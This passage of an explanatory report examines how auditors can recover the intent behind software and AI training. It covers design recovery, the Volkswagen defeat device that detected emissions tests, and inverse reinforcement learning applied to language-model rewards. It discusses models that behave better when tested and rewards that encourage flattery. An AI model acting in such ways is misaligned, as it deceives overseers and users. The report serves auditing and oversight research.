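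The aviation rules are still developing. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The target date for the committee's standard moved from June to December 2026. The draft presented in 2025 covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes models that continue to learn in service and the most safety-critical functions. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later edition, but EASA addressed it in a proposed new version of its concept paper, released in June 2026.

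None of this guidance can fully replace the backward link from code to requirement. A reviewer can check which requirement each part of a conventional program meets, but a network's behaviour cannot be broken into a list of parts to check. Testers can therefore find behaviour that nobody asked for only if they happen to provoke it.

Requirements for chatbots are also much vaguer than those for aircraft. A requirement that a network find runways in rain applies to a limited set of images, and engineers can measure whether the network meets it. A requirement that a chatbot be helpful could apply to nearly all of its training data, so linking the requirement to that data would reveal very little about what the developer wanted.

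A chatbot developer could still apply the backward check to its training pipeline, because people write the reward code, the data filters and the instructions to raters. If the reward code favoured longer conversations and no requirement mentioned them, an auditor would have as much reason to question it as the reviewer who found the code that quietened the cockpit warning. But the check would not catch flattery that the chatbot learned from slightly biased raters, because their ratings would be linked to the requirement for helpful answers.

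## What can program code and its history show about why it was written?

When nobody has kept the links between requirements and code, an investigator can read the program, compare its versions and look up what programmers wrote when they changed it. This evidence usually shows what the code does and when somebody added it, but it is a much less reliable guide to why anyone wanted it.

### Recovering a design from code

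In 1990 Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross defined reverse engineering as analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and describing it in another form or more abstractly. Design recovery adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to what the investigator observes, according to the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*. Ted Biggerstaff, who wrote an influential article on design recovery in 1989, also included personal experience among design recovery's sources. Programmers sometimes call this work software archaeology, especially when the original authors have left.

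Sometimes the information an investigator needs is elsewhere in the program. Ornburn and Rugaber's *Recognition and Representation of Design Decisions* describes a loop that reads records from a file and counts them. A programmer who has to make the loop skip invalid records must decide whether to keep counting them. The loop alone doesn't show which is right. If the program later divides a total by the count to get an average, she should probably leave the invalid records out, but if it reports the count as the size of the file, she should include them.

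Some purposes are easy to recognise. LeBlanc, Ornburn and Rugaber, in *Recognizing Design Decisions in Programs*, analyse a routine that finds where a mathematical function equals zero. One of its inputs only switches on two statements that print the routine's progress, so they conclude that those statements are for debugging. But they also point out that programmers often don't record the alternatives or their reasons, which leaves the code as the only trace of a decision. For example, a programmer who limits a list to 100 entries may have calculated that 100 would be enough, or may have picked a round number without thinking.

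The purpose may also have changed since somebody wrote the code. Rugaber (1994) warns in *White Paper on Reverse Engineering* that after years of repairs and additions, a program may have no single purpose left to find. Similarly, according to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Taxonomy*, the designs people recover may not be the original ones.

Professional programmers have the same trouble with code they work on every day. In a 2006 survey at Microsoft by Thomas LaToza and colleagues, about two thirds of developers called understanding the rationale behind code a serious problem. In 2010 LaToza and Brad Myers asked 179 developers which questions about code they had recently found hard to answer. The most common kinds of question were about what code was intended to do and why it was written that way.

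### Inferring rules from common practice

Specification mining is the automatic inference of rules that a program seems to follow. One tool, Daikon, starts with many simple hypotheses, such as that one variable never exceeds another, and discards any that a run of the program contradicts. The surviving rules may reflect the runs rather than the design. If every order used to test a shop's software has fewer than 50 items, Daikon could report that orders are always smaller than 50, although nobody meant to impose a limit.

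In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) use source code to infer what programmers believed, without running the code. They distinguish beliefs that a programmer must have held from beliefs she may have held. One piece of Linux code checks whether a reference to a hardware card is empty and, if it is, uses the reference to print an error message. The check implies that the programmer believed the reference was empty at that point, and the use implies that she believed it was not. One of these beliefs must be wrong, and a tool can detect the contradiction without knowing what the programmer wanted.

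Beliefs that a programmer may have held require statistics. Programs that do several things at once use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data simultaneously. If programmers nearly always take a particular lock before using a variable, they probably believe that the lock protects it, and an access without the lock is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues rank the suspected mistakes by

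z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of accesses, e is the number that follow the rule, and p₀ is an expected rate, usually 0.9. If programmers held the lock in 99 of 100 accesses, z is (0.99 − 0.9)/0.03 = 3. If they held it in 9 of 10, z is 0. The score rises with both the consistency of the practice and the number of examples, so 999 in 1,000 scores more than 10.

A person then inspects the suspected mistakes from the top of the ranking and stops when too many are false alarms. One of Engler and colleagues' checkers looked for results that programmers had used without first checking for failure. It produced 195 bugs and 37 false alarms in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. More than half of the bugs involved routines that the researchers had not known could fail. The researchers had no inside knowledge of either system, so they sent almost all of their findings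 to the maintainers, who fixed many of the bugs.

A practice with a high score is common, but it may still be a mistake. In one commercial system, four pieces of code checked whether a routine had failed, although it no longer could. An early version could fail, and later programmers copied the old checks after the routine changed. In Linux, somebody pasted the same memory error into seven places.

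Copying also undermines the calculation, because the formula treats every access as separate evidence. Suppose that 90 of the 99 accesses with the lock were copies of one piece of code. Counting those 90 as one decision leaves 10 decisions to use the lock and one not to, and z falls from 3 to about 0.1.

Even without copying, the method can't distinguish an oversight from a deliberate exception. It would flag a missing lock whether the programmer forgot it or left it out to make the program faster, knowing that no other task would be running.

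### Recovering decisions from a project's history

Most software teams keep their code in a version control system, which records each change, who made it and when, usually with a short message. Many also use an issue tracker, where people report bugs and propose features. These records can include reasons for a change that are missing from the finished code. If an engineer at an AI company added a bonus for long conversations to the reward code, they might write in the message that the aim was to retain users, or they might just write "update settings".

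Shahbazian, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering Architectural Design Decisions*, built a tool called RecovAr that combines the two kinds of record. It works as follows:

1. RecovAr groups the code in each version of a program into components, either by how the parts depend on one another or by what their wording suggests they are about.
2. It matches the components of successive versions and lists what changed.
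3. It finds the resolved issues for each version and the code that programmers modified to resolve them.
4. It connects an issue to a structural change if they involve the same code, and treats each connected group of issues and changes as one design decision.

In an early version of Hadoop, a system for processing data on many computers, RecovAr linked a new logging component to an issue about separating users' logs from the system's. The issue's title did not give the reason for the separation, but the full entry explained that system messages were cluttering the users' logs and needed to be deleted more often.

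The researchers tested RecovAr on 68 versions of Hadoop and 36 of Struts, a framework for web applications. No list of the true decisions existed, so two PhD students scored each recovered decision on four criteria: whether its reasons were clear, whether they belonged together, whether the changes were related to them, and whether the changes were few enough to understand quickly. A decision counted as valid if it at least partly met three of the criteria. By this standard, 76 per cent of the decisions recovered from Hadoop and 78 per cent of those from Struts were valid.

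Shahbazian and colleagues measured RecovAr's recall as the share of structural changes it had connected to an issue. Recall was about 20 per cent at first. It rose to an average of 73 per cent, with a range of 63 to 85 per cent, after they excluded changes in outside software that the projects had imported.

These figures overstate how often RecovAr finds the real reason for a change. The students judged whether an explanation was clear and relevant, and nobody asked the original developers whether it was true. An issue can also describe a problem without explaining why the team chose one solution over another.

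Some changes had no usable issue because programmers had never linked them to one or had entered the wrong version number. In an ordinary project, such gaps are mostly due to carelessness. But someone who adds code for an improper purpose has good reason not to open an issue about it, so a tool like RecovAr is likely to miss the decisions that matter most in an investigation of misconduct.

### Explanations written by language models

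A language model can write a specification for a program or suggest reasons for a decision, but its answer may not match what the programmer had in mind. SpecGen, which Lezhi Ma and colleagues presented in 2025, has a language model write a formal specification and revises it until an automatic verifier accepts it. It produced an accepted specification for 279 of 385 programs. But the verifier checks the specification against the code, so a specification that accurately describes a programmer's mistake will pass.

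In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025), Xiyu Zhou and colleagues had five language models explain decisions about 100 software design problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Depending on the prompting method, the models produced 63 to 72 per cent of the arguments human experts had given. About 27 per cent of the models' arguments matched an expert's, but the researchers considered most of the others helpful too, and only 2 to 3 per cent potentially misleading.

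A model's good arguments for a design are useful to somebody making a decision, but they create a problem for an investigator, because the designer may never have thought of them. A better model would probably produce more good arguments without showing which ones the designer relied on.

### Volkswagen's cars on the road and in the laboratory

The Volkswagen emissions case is a model for proving intent because investigators eventually had measurements, code, internal documents and confessions. The case began with the finding that Volkswagen's cars emitted far more nitrogen oxide (NOx) on the road than in standard laboratory tests. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars with portable equipment for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed, and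 another 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that two of the three cars were also tested in the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

This alone did not prove that anyone had cheated. Cars often pollute more on the road, where drivers climb hills and accelerate harder than in a test. Daniel Carder, who works at the university's emissions centre, said of a later study that a gap of three to four times would not surprise him (WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017)). After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan,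 about 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, by an average of more than six times. The manufacturers said legal exemptions allowed them to reduce emission controls in some conditions.

Exceeding the emissions limit is very weak evidence that a car has a hidden cheating program. Even if every car with such a program exceeds the limit, and 90 per cent of other diesels do too, exceeding it multiplies the odds that a car has the program by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Emissions of 35 times the limit are more suspicious, but a broken part could still be the cause.

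### How the software recognised a test

In the standard US emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the firmware (built-in software) of the engine control unit that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen. They found a condition called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which depended on several checks. When it was on, the car used the settings for emissions tests.

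| Check | Effect | Would a real noise control need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant, fuel and oil between −50 and 140°C, and air pressure of at least 795 hectopascals, when the engine starts | Allows the test settings | Perhaps, since temperature and altitude affect how fuel burns |
| Time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point | Ends the test settings | Perhaps, if the engine is noisier when cold |
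| Number of engine revolutions | Ends the test settings | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Distance travelled compared with time, from 2007 | Ends the test settings once the car has departed from every stored pattern | No obvious reason |
| Angle of the steering wheel, in some 2014 versions | Helps to distinguish a test from driving | No obvious reason |

The check of distance against time is the most revealing. For each stored pattern, the software calculated the minimum and maximum distance a car should have covered by a given moment. If the car went outside those limits even once, the software ruled out that pattern for the rest of the journey. For example, the main US city test covers 17.8 km in about 31 minutes, so a driver who has covered 20 km in the first ten minutes, on a motorway at 120 km/h, can't be taking that test. Several of the stored patterns closely matched official tests.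 A designer who only wanted a quieter engine would have had no reason to include them.

The software's default is also evidence of its purpose. It treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. This made it less likely to miss a real test, which could make the car fail, but more likely to misclassify road driving as a test, which would make the car run more cleanly than it had to.

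Contag and colleagues also wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for this kind of check. It flagged 406 of 926 firmware files as containing a possible device for defeating emissions tests. In at least 268 of these, the acoustic condition could change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, and the stored settings confirmed that it did in 247. Recirculating exhaust gas reduces NOx but produces more soot, so recirculating less on the road would have reduced wear on the soot filter. The New York attorney general alleged that the filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles, although Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

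The firmware is strong evidence that somebody wanted the cars to recognise official tests and behave differently in them, but it does not show who. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and Volkswagen filled in values such as time limits and stored patterns. The researchers interpreted the firmware with the help of technical documents from car enthusiasts' websites. Because of that source, it was not certain that the documents were authentic, although key parts matched the code.

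Other defeat devices are harder to interpret from the code alone. About 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when a standard test would be ending, the Fiat 500X began cleaning its NOx catalyst less often. A timer could have an innocent purpose, but the technical documents labelled one set of instructions "homologation" (official approval) and the other "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had denied that its cars could detect a laboratory test.

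General Motors set some Cadillacs of the early 1990s to change the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because the engines had been stalling. Official tests were done with the air conditioning off, and on the road the cars exceeded the limit for carbon monoxide. If GM only wanted to stop the stalling, the extra pollution was a side effect. GM still had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. US law defines a defeat device mainly by how it reduces emission control in normal driving and whether an exemption applies, so a car can contain one even if nobody meant to cheat.

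### What the people at Volkswagen knew

Evidence of who made the decisions came mainly from inside Volkswagen. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limits and attract enough customers. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the engine, gave the same explanation when he pleaded guilty, according to a court document titled *Information*.

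On 17 May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer emailed colleagues about software that the company had borrowed from its subsidiary Audi. He called its acoustic function "pure [cycle-beating]", meaning a way to cheat emissions tests, and wrote that they could "absolutely not" use it in that form for the American project. The email shows that at least one engineer understood the function's purpose, but read alone, it could suggest that Volkswagen rejected the function.

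The email also shows that an engineer had recognised the cheating a year before stored test patterns first appeared in the firmware, in May 2007. The checks in earlier versions could plausibly have belonged to a noise control, so an investigator with only the code might conclude that the cheating began in 2007.

In the autumn of 2006, engineers objected to the software and raised it with the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. They explained its purpose and design to him at a meeting that November. He decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In October 2007, after another argument, his successor approved the project again, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the software.

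Events in 2012 came close to a real-life test of whether the company would adapt. Parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. The engineers responded by making the software better at recognising tests, although the failures would have been a good reason to remove it if it had been a forgotten leftover. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers.

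Some employees objected again, but a senior supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen later installed it in existing cars through an update that employees falsely described as an improvement. Contag and colleagues independently found a steering check in four firmware files for the Volkswagen Passat. The files were apparently released in December 2014, when CARB was already asking about the cars' emissions.

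By then supervisors had decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. In August 2015 supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the regulator, but one employee disobeyed and revealed that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. Contag and colleagues published their analysis after the admission, so it confirmed the cheating and explained how it worked rather than exposing it.

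Two supervisors also told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document that illustrated how the software worked, and other employees deleted files in 2015 when they expected an order to preserve them. Concealment like this shows that people expected trouble if regulators found out. It is weaker evidence of why engineers built the software, because employees who had discovered somebody else's cheating might also have hidden it to protect the company.

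### What exactly did Volkswagen intend?

Each kind of evidence filled gaps left by the others. Without the road tests, Volkswagen could have argued that the software made little practical difference. An outsider without the firmware would have had to trust what employees wrote and confessed about how it worked. Managers could have blamed Bosch or a few engineers if there had been no documents or testimony. The record of the November meeting made it very hard to claim that the software was an accident or that nobody in charge had understood it.

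Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*). It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 vehicles, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). IAV, an engineering company that helped design, test and install the software, agreed to a $35 million penalty (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Volkswagen*).

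Under the counterfactual definitions of intention, this evidence proves that Volkswagen aimed to deceive regulators, because it would have had no use for the software if the cars could have obtained approval without it. It also aimed to weaken the emission controls on the road. In the larger 3.0-litre cars, for instance, this saved the fluid that removes NOx, so Audi could fit a smaller tank and leave more room for luggage. But nobody appears to have wanted the NOx itself. Volkswagen would have had the same reasons to install the software even if the same amount of pollution would have entered the air anyway, so the pollution was a side effect that its supervisors foresaw but, by these definitions, did not intend.

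The plea also doesn't show that everyone at the company shared the aim. Several engineers opposed the software, and the statement of facts defines "supervisors" as employees below the management board. Volkswagen accepted responsibility because US law attributes employees' acts to their company. Volkswagen and the prosecutors negotiated the statement, and they acknowledge in it that they left out some of the facts they knew.

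An AI model that behaves better when tested would be harder to investigate, because its weights contain no labelled settings or stored test patterns to compare with official ones.

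## Can a training objective, or the aim behind it, be recovered mathematically?

A language model's weights are unlabelled, but training adjusted them to suit a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, so it could help an auditor recover a finished model's training objective. A related method, inverse reward design, starts with the objective and infers what the designer wanted.

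### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat writing as a series of decisions. At each step, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next situation. This specifies everything except the reward. The difficulty in recovering the reward is identifiability, meaning whether even unlimited evidence of the kind available could single out one reward.

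In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way of changing a reward, called potential shaping, that never changes which behaviour is best. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, provided it is zero once the response has ended.

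Suppose that R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let Φ be 5 for an unfinished response that opens with a compliment and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 1. Then R′ adds 5 for the compliment and subtracts 5 when the response ends, so the compliment doesn't change the total reward. Over any response, the terms that R′ adds to R sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the best behaviour stays the same. An auditor who recovered R′ and looked only at the first few tokens would conclude that the developer had rewarded flattery.

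*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains uncertain about a reward function given different kinds of evidence, even in unlimited amounts.

| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often each action occurs, if better actions are more likely by a known rule | Potential shaping, and how the reward is split among an action's possible outcomes |
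| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for events that cannot occur from those starting points |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least as much as noisy ones, plus the overall scale |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes indicates how large the difference in reward is. If raters pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55 times in 100, the usual formula gives a difference of 0.2. The flattering answer's reward could be higher by any amount if they pick it every time. Estimating the difference this way works only if the raters' mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

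A reward that fits all the evidence may also misjudge actions in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action can have several outcomes, and their probabilities differ in the new environment, some kinds of evidence put no limit on what the action is worth there. The problem is less serious for a chatbot, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It matters more for a model that operates websites, because the pages it visits in use may respond differently from those in training.

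### Calculating a reward from two models

An auditor can get a much more exact answer if the developer trained the model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that entered the reinforcement learning stage. For a prompt x, training then tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for response y, π gives the probabilities in the model under training, and π_ref gives those in the reference model. The average is over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

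The best possible π follows in four steps:

1. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).
3. Put this expression for r into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).
4. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best answer.

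If training reached that optimum, the equation in step 2 gives the reward. Its last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this equation to train models on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also showed that rewards differing only by a term of this kind lead to the same optimum, so an auditor cannot recover that term from the finished model.

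Suppose the reference model gave a flattering answer and a plain one with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model gives the flattering one with probability 0.9. Using the formula for reward differences in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the flattering answer's advantage is

β × [ln(0.9/0.5) − ln(0.1/0.5)] = β ln 9 ≈ 2.2β.

The auditor can calculate the probabilities from the weights of the two models but can't calculate β from them, because it is a setting in the training code. If β was 0.05, the difference in reward was 0.11, and raters following the usual formula would have preferred the flattering answer 53 times in 100. If β was 1, they would have preferred it 90 times in 100. The finished model would be the same in both cases because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it.

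The reference model matters even more, because it can change the sign of the inferred reward difference. If the reference model had already given the flattering answer with probability 0.95, the difference would be about −0.75β. Training would have discouraged flattery, although the finished model still flatters nine times in ten. An auditor with only the finished model can't tell whether the developer rewarded or discouraged flattery.

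Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current version during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round reaches its optimum, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. After four rounds, an auditor who used the original reference model and the β in the settings file would overestimate the difference in reward fourfold. In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. In experiments, replacing the reference model and using a smaller β earned similar scores from the reward model, but replacing the reference model produced better answers by the true measure.

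The calculation also produces a reward for models trained without one. Any model is the exact optimum for a reward equal to β times its own log ratio, even if the developer trained it only to imitate examples. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes a similar point about its own training method, in which this implied reward keeps changing as the model does. The calculation therefore finds a reward that would explain the change between two models, but an auditor needs training records to know whether the developer used it.

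### When training stops early

Most training runs stop before they reach the optimum. Suppose the run in the example stopped when the probability of the flattering answer had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, short of the optimal 0.9. The auditor would calculate a reward difference of β ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85β, which is less than 40 per cent of the true figure.

The developer might have had little reason to continue training. Step 3 of the derivation shows that a model's shortfall from the best possible score is β times its divergence from π*. The shortfall was 0.51β at the start and 0.15β when training stopped, so the run had achieved 70 per cent of the available improvement. A model can score close to the maximum and still give a badly wrong estimate of the reward.

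The error varies between responses, so the auditor can't correct it with a single multiplier. Training raises or lowers the probability of responses the model tries, but the probability of a response it never tried may have changed only because that response resembles ones it did try. The ranking of the most common responses is probably more reliable than the distances between them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that finding the best response from preference data is much easier than getting all the probabilities right.

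When an automatic check supplies the reward, prompts that the model already answers well produce only weak updates, according to *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025). If a developer strongly rewarded correct arithmetic in a model that was already good at it, an auditor who compared the model before and after training would find hardly any difference.

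### Recovering a reward for non-toxic text

A log ratio scores one response at a time, without showing what the high-scoring responses have in common. *IR³* (2026) makes this criticism of the rewards implied by direct preference optimisation and instead builds a separate reward network whose components an auditor can examine. To say that training rewarded politeness, for example, an auditor needs a reward expressed in terms of text features.

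Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a reward from two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then collected non-toxic outputs from each trained model and toxic outputs from the version before training, and looked for a score that put the non-toxic outputs ahead by a clear margin. The score was a weighted sum of the numbers that the earlier version uses to represent a text internally. When fitting the score, they penalised cases where a toxic text outscored a non-toxic one more heavily than they rewarded correct rankings.

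The researchers tested the recovered rewards on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic comments that they had kept out of the fitting.

| | 70 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy given in the main results | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Non-toxic comments classified correctly | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Toxic comments classified correctly | 50% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy implied by those two rates | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of "up to 85%". This is lower than the 88.52 per cent in the main results but matches the 84.6 per cent implied by the larger model's error rates. The implied figures are safer to use because anyone can calculate them from the number of mistakes. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

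The two recovered rewards also made opposite mistakes. The reward recovered from the smaller model missed half of the toxic comments, while the one from the larger model flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. An auditor might have concluded that one developer tolerated toxicity and the other was too strict, although both models had the same training goal.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for an audit, because it compares the recovered reward with human labels, while an auditor wants to know what training actually rewarded, including any errors. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the actual training reward on only 72 per cent of the test comments. In 14.6 per cent of cases, it matched the human label and the training reward did not. Those cases count as errors in a reconstruction, even though they would improve a toxicity filter.

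Each of the 60 rounds of fitting produced a slightly different reward. Eight of the rewards recovered from the smaller model performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly favoured harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because developers can choose among the rewards for further training. An auditor, however, would have several accounts of the same objective and no way to choose between them. The method also failed when training had barely changed the model. In one such case, the reward recovered from the 70-million-parameter model classified every comment as non-toxic.

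The task was narrow. The researchers sorted the outputs into toxic and non-toxic before they began, so the experiment tested whether the method could measure an aim they had already named. Discovering an unknown aim is harder, and blind audits are a better test of that.

### A range of rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, addresses the problem of multiple answers by calculating a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. The researchers collect one response to each prompt from the model before detoxification and one from the model after it. They represent each response as a list of features φ and define its reward as θ·φ, a weighted sum with unknown weights θ. The probability that the later model's response beats the earlier one's follows the usual formula for raters' preferences,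 with the difference in reward multiplied by a fixed constant α. The method starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, then updates these curves with the evidence from all the pairs to produce a distribution called the posterior.

The method is closely related to the log-ratio formula. With α at 1, the score that best predicts which model wrote a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. The method therefore estimates r/β from samples, as far as a weighted sum of the features can express it. It cannot detect any habit the model already had before detoxification.

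Bou and colleagues fed in the evidence in five rounds and measured how much the posterior narrowed, using the log-determinant of its covariance. This figure falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For a Meta Llama model with about a billion parameters, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The figure is a total over all the weights. If they used all 2,048 numbers in the model's internal representation as features, the uncertainty about a typical weight fell by only about 16 per cent, although the researchers call the reduction in ambiguity dramatic. Accuracy on the pairs hardly changed, at 76.0 per cent with one round and 75.2 per cent with five.

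A narrower posterior is also not necessarily more accurate. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, more evidence will make the method more confident in the weighted sum that fits best, even though it is wrong.

The most useful part of the method may be its estimate of uncertainty about the recovered reward, which can indicate when not to trust that reward. The researchers tested this by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checking whether uncertainty was higher for the affected responses. When an affected response was compared with an ordinary one, the affected one had higher uncertainty about 87 per cent of the time. An ordinary toxicity classifier ranked the affected response higher about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

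Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about the reward and a text's distance from the data used to fit it. Much of that correlation follows from the mathematics. When a reward is a weighted sum, uncertainty about the weights makes the reward more uncertain for texts with unusually large feature values, which are also far from the rest of the data.

Larger models gave somewhat better results, and a test on helpfulness gave weaker ones than toxicity did.

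| | Llama, about 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Toxicity: chance that a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness: pairs ranked correctly | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Helpfulness: chance that a helpful text outscores an unhelpful one | 70% | 70% |

As a final check, the researchers retrained the original model with the recovered toxicity rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real reward. This shows that the later rewards were good enough to use, but it is weaker evidence that they were the same as the real one, since many rewards produce similar behaviour.

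Both experiments depend on the features and on having the earlier model. Joselowitz and colleagues state that the features must be rich enough to separate desirable from undesirable behaviour, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that poor features can hide the structure of the task. If flattering answers in the sample are always longer than plain ones, either method could report a reward for length. The earlier model supplies both the comparison responses and the features, so an auditor who has only the released version can't repeat either procedure. Both methods work without β, but they can't recover the true size of the reward unless β is known.

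### From the written reward to the wanted one

An auditor who has the reward code still has to find out what the developer wanted from it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good results, by their own standards, in the environment they had in mind.

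Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward and w the weights in the reward the designer really wanted. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The probability that the designer would write w̃ is then proportional to e^(c w·φ̃), where c measures how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(c w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and Z(w) adds up e^(c w·φ̃) for every reward the designer could have written.

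In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, and there is none in the training environment, so her reward leaves it out. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive into it if it takes the reward literally.

Suppose Alice could have written either a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it. If there is no lava in training, both produce the same behaviour, so she is equally likely to write either one whatever she thinks of lava, and a reward that ignores lava is no evidence of her view.

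Now suppose that the training environment did contain lava, and that Alice wants the robot to avoid it. By her standards, the reward that ignores lava produces behaviour worth 2, and the one that penalises it produces behaviour worth 5. With c at 1, she would choose the reward that ignores lava with probability e²/(e² + e⁵), or about 5 per cent. A designer who did not care about lava would choose it half the time, so a reward that ignores lava would now be evidence, by about ten to one, that its designer did not care about lava.

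The same reasoning applies to a chatbot developer whose reward has no penalty for flattery. If none of the team's tests measured flattery, the missing penalty is weak evidence of what the team wanted. If the team saw flattery increase in its tests and left the reward unchanged, the omission is much stronger evidence that it did not mind. An auditor therefore needs to know which results the developer looked at, as well as what the reward code contained.

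Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered measures that agree in training and diverge later. In one version, the robot had two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly during training, and Alice's reward could have relied on either. After deployment, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. High user ratings and useful answers may similarly go together in a developer's training data, so a reward for ratings doesn't show which the developer cared about.

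In simulated grids where 5 per cent of the test terrain was lava, robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort the terrain into known types. Robots that took the reward literally were then fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target, and inferring the range of rewards was harder from the sorted terrain than from the raw sensor readings.

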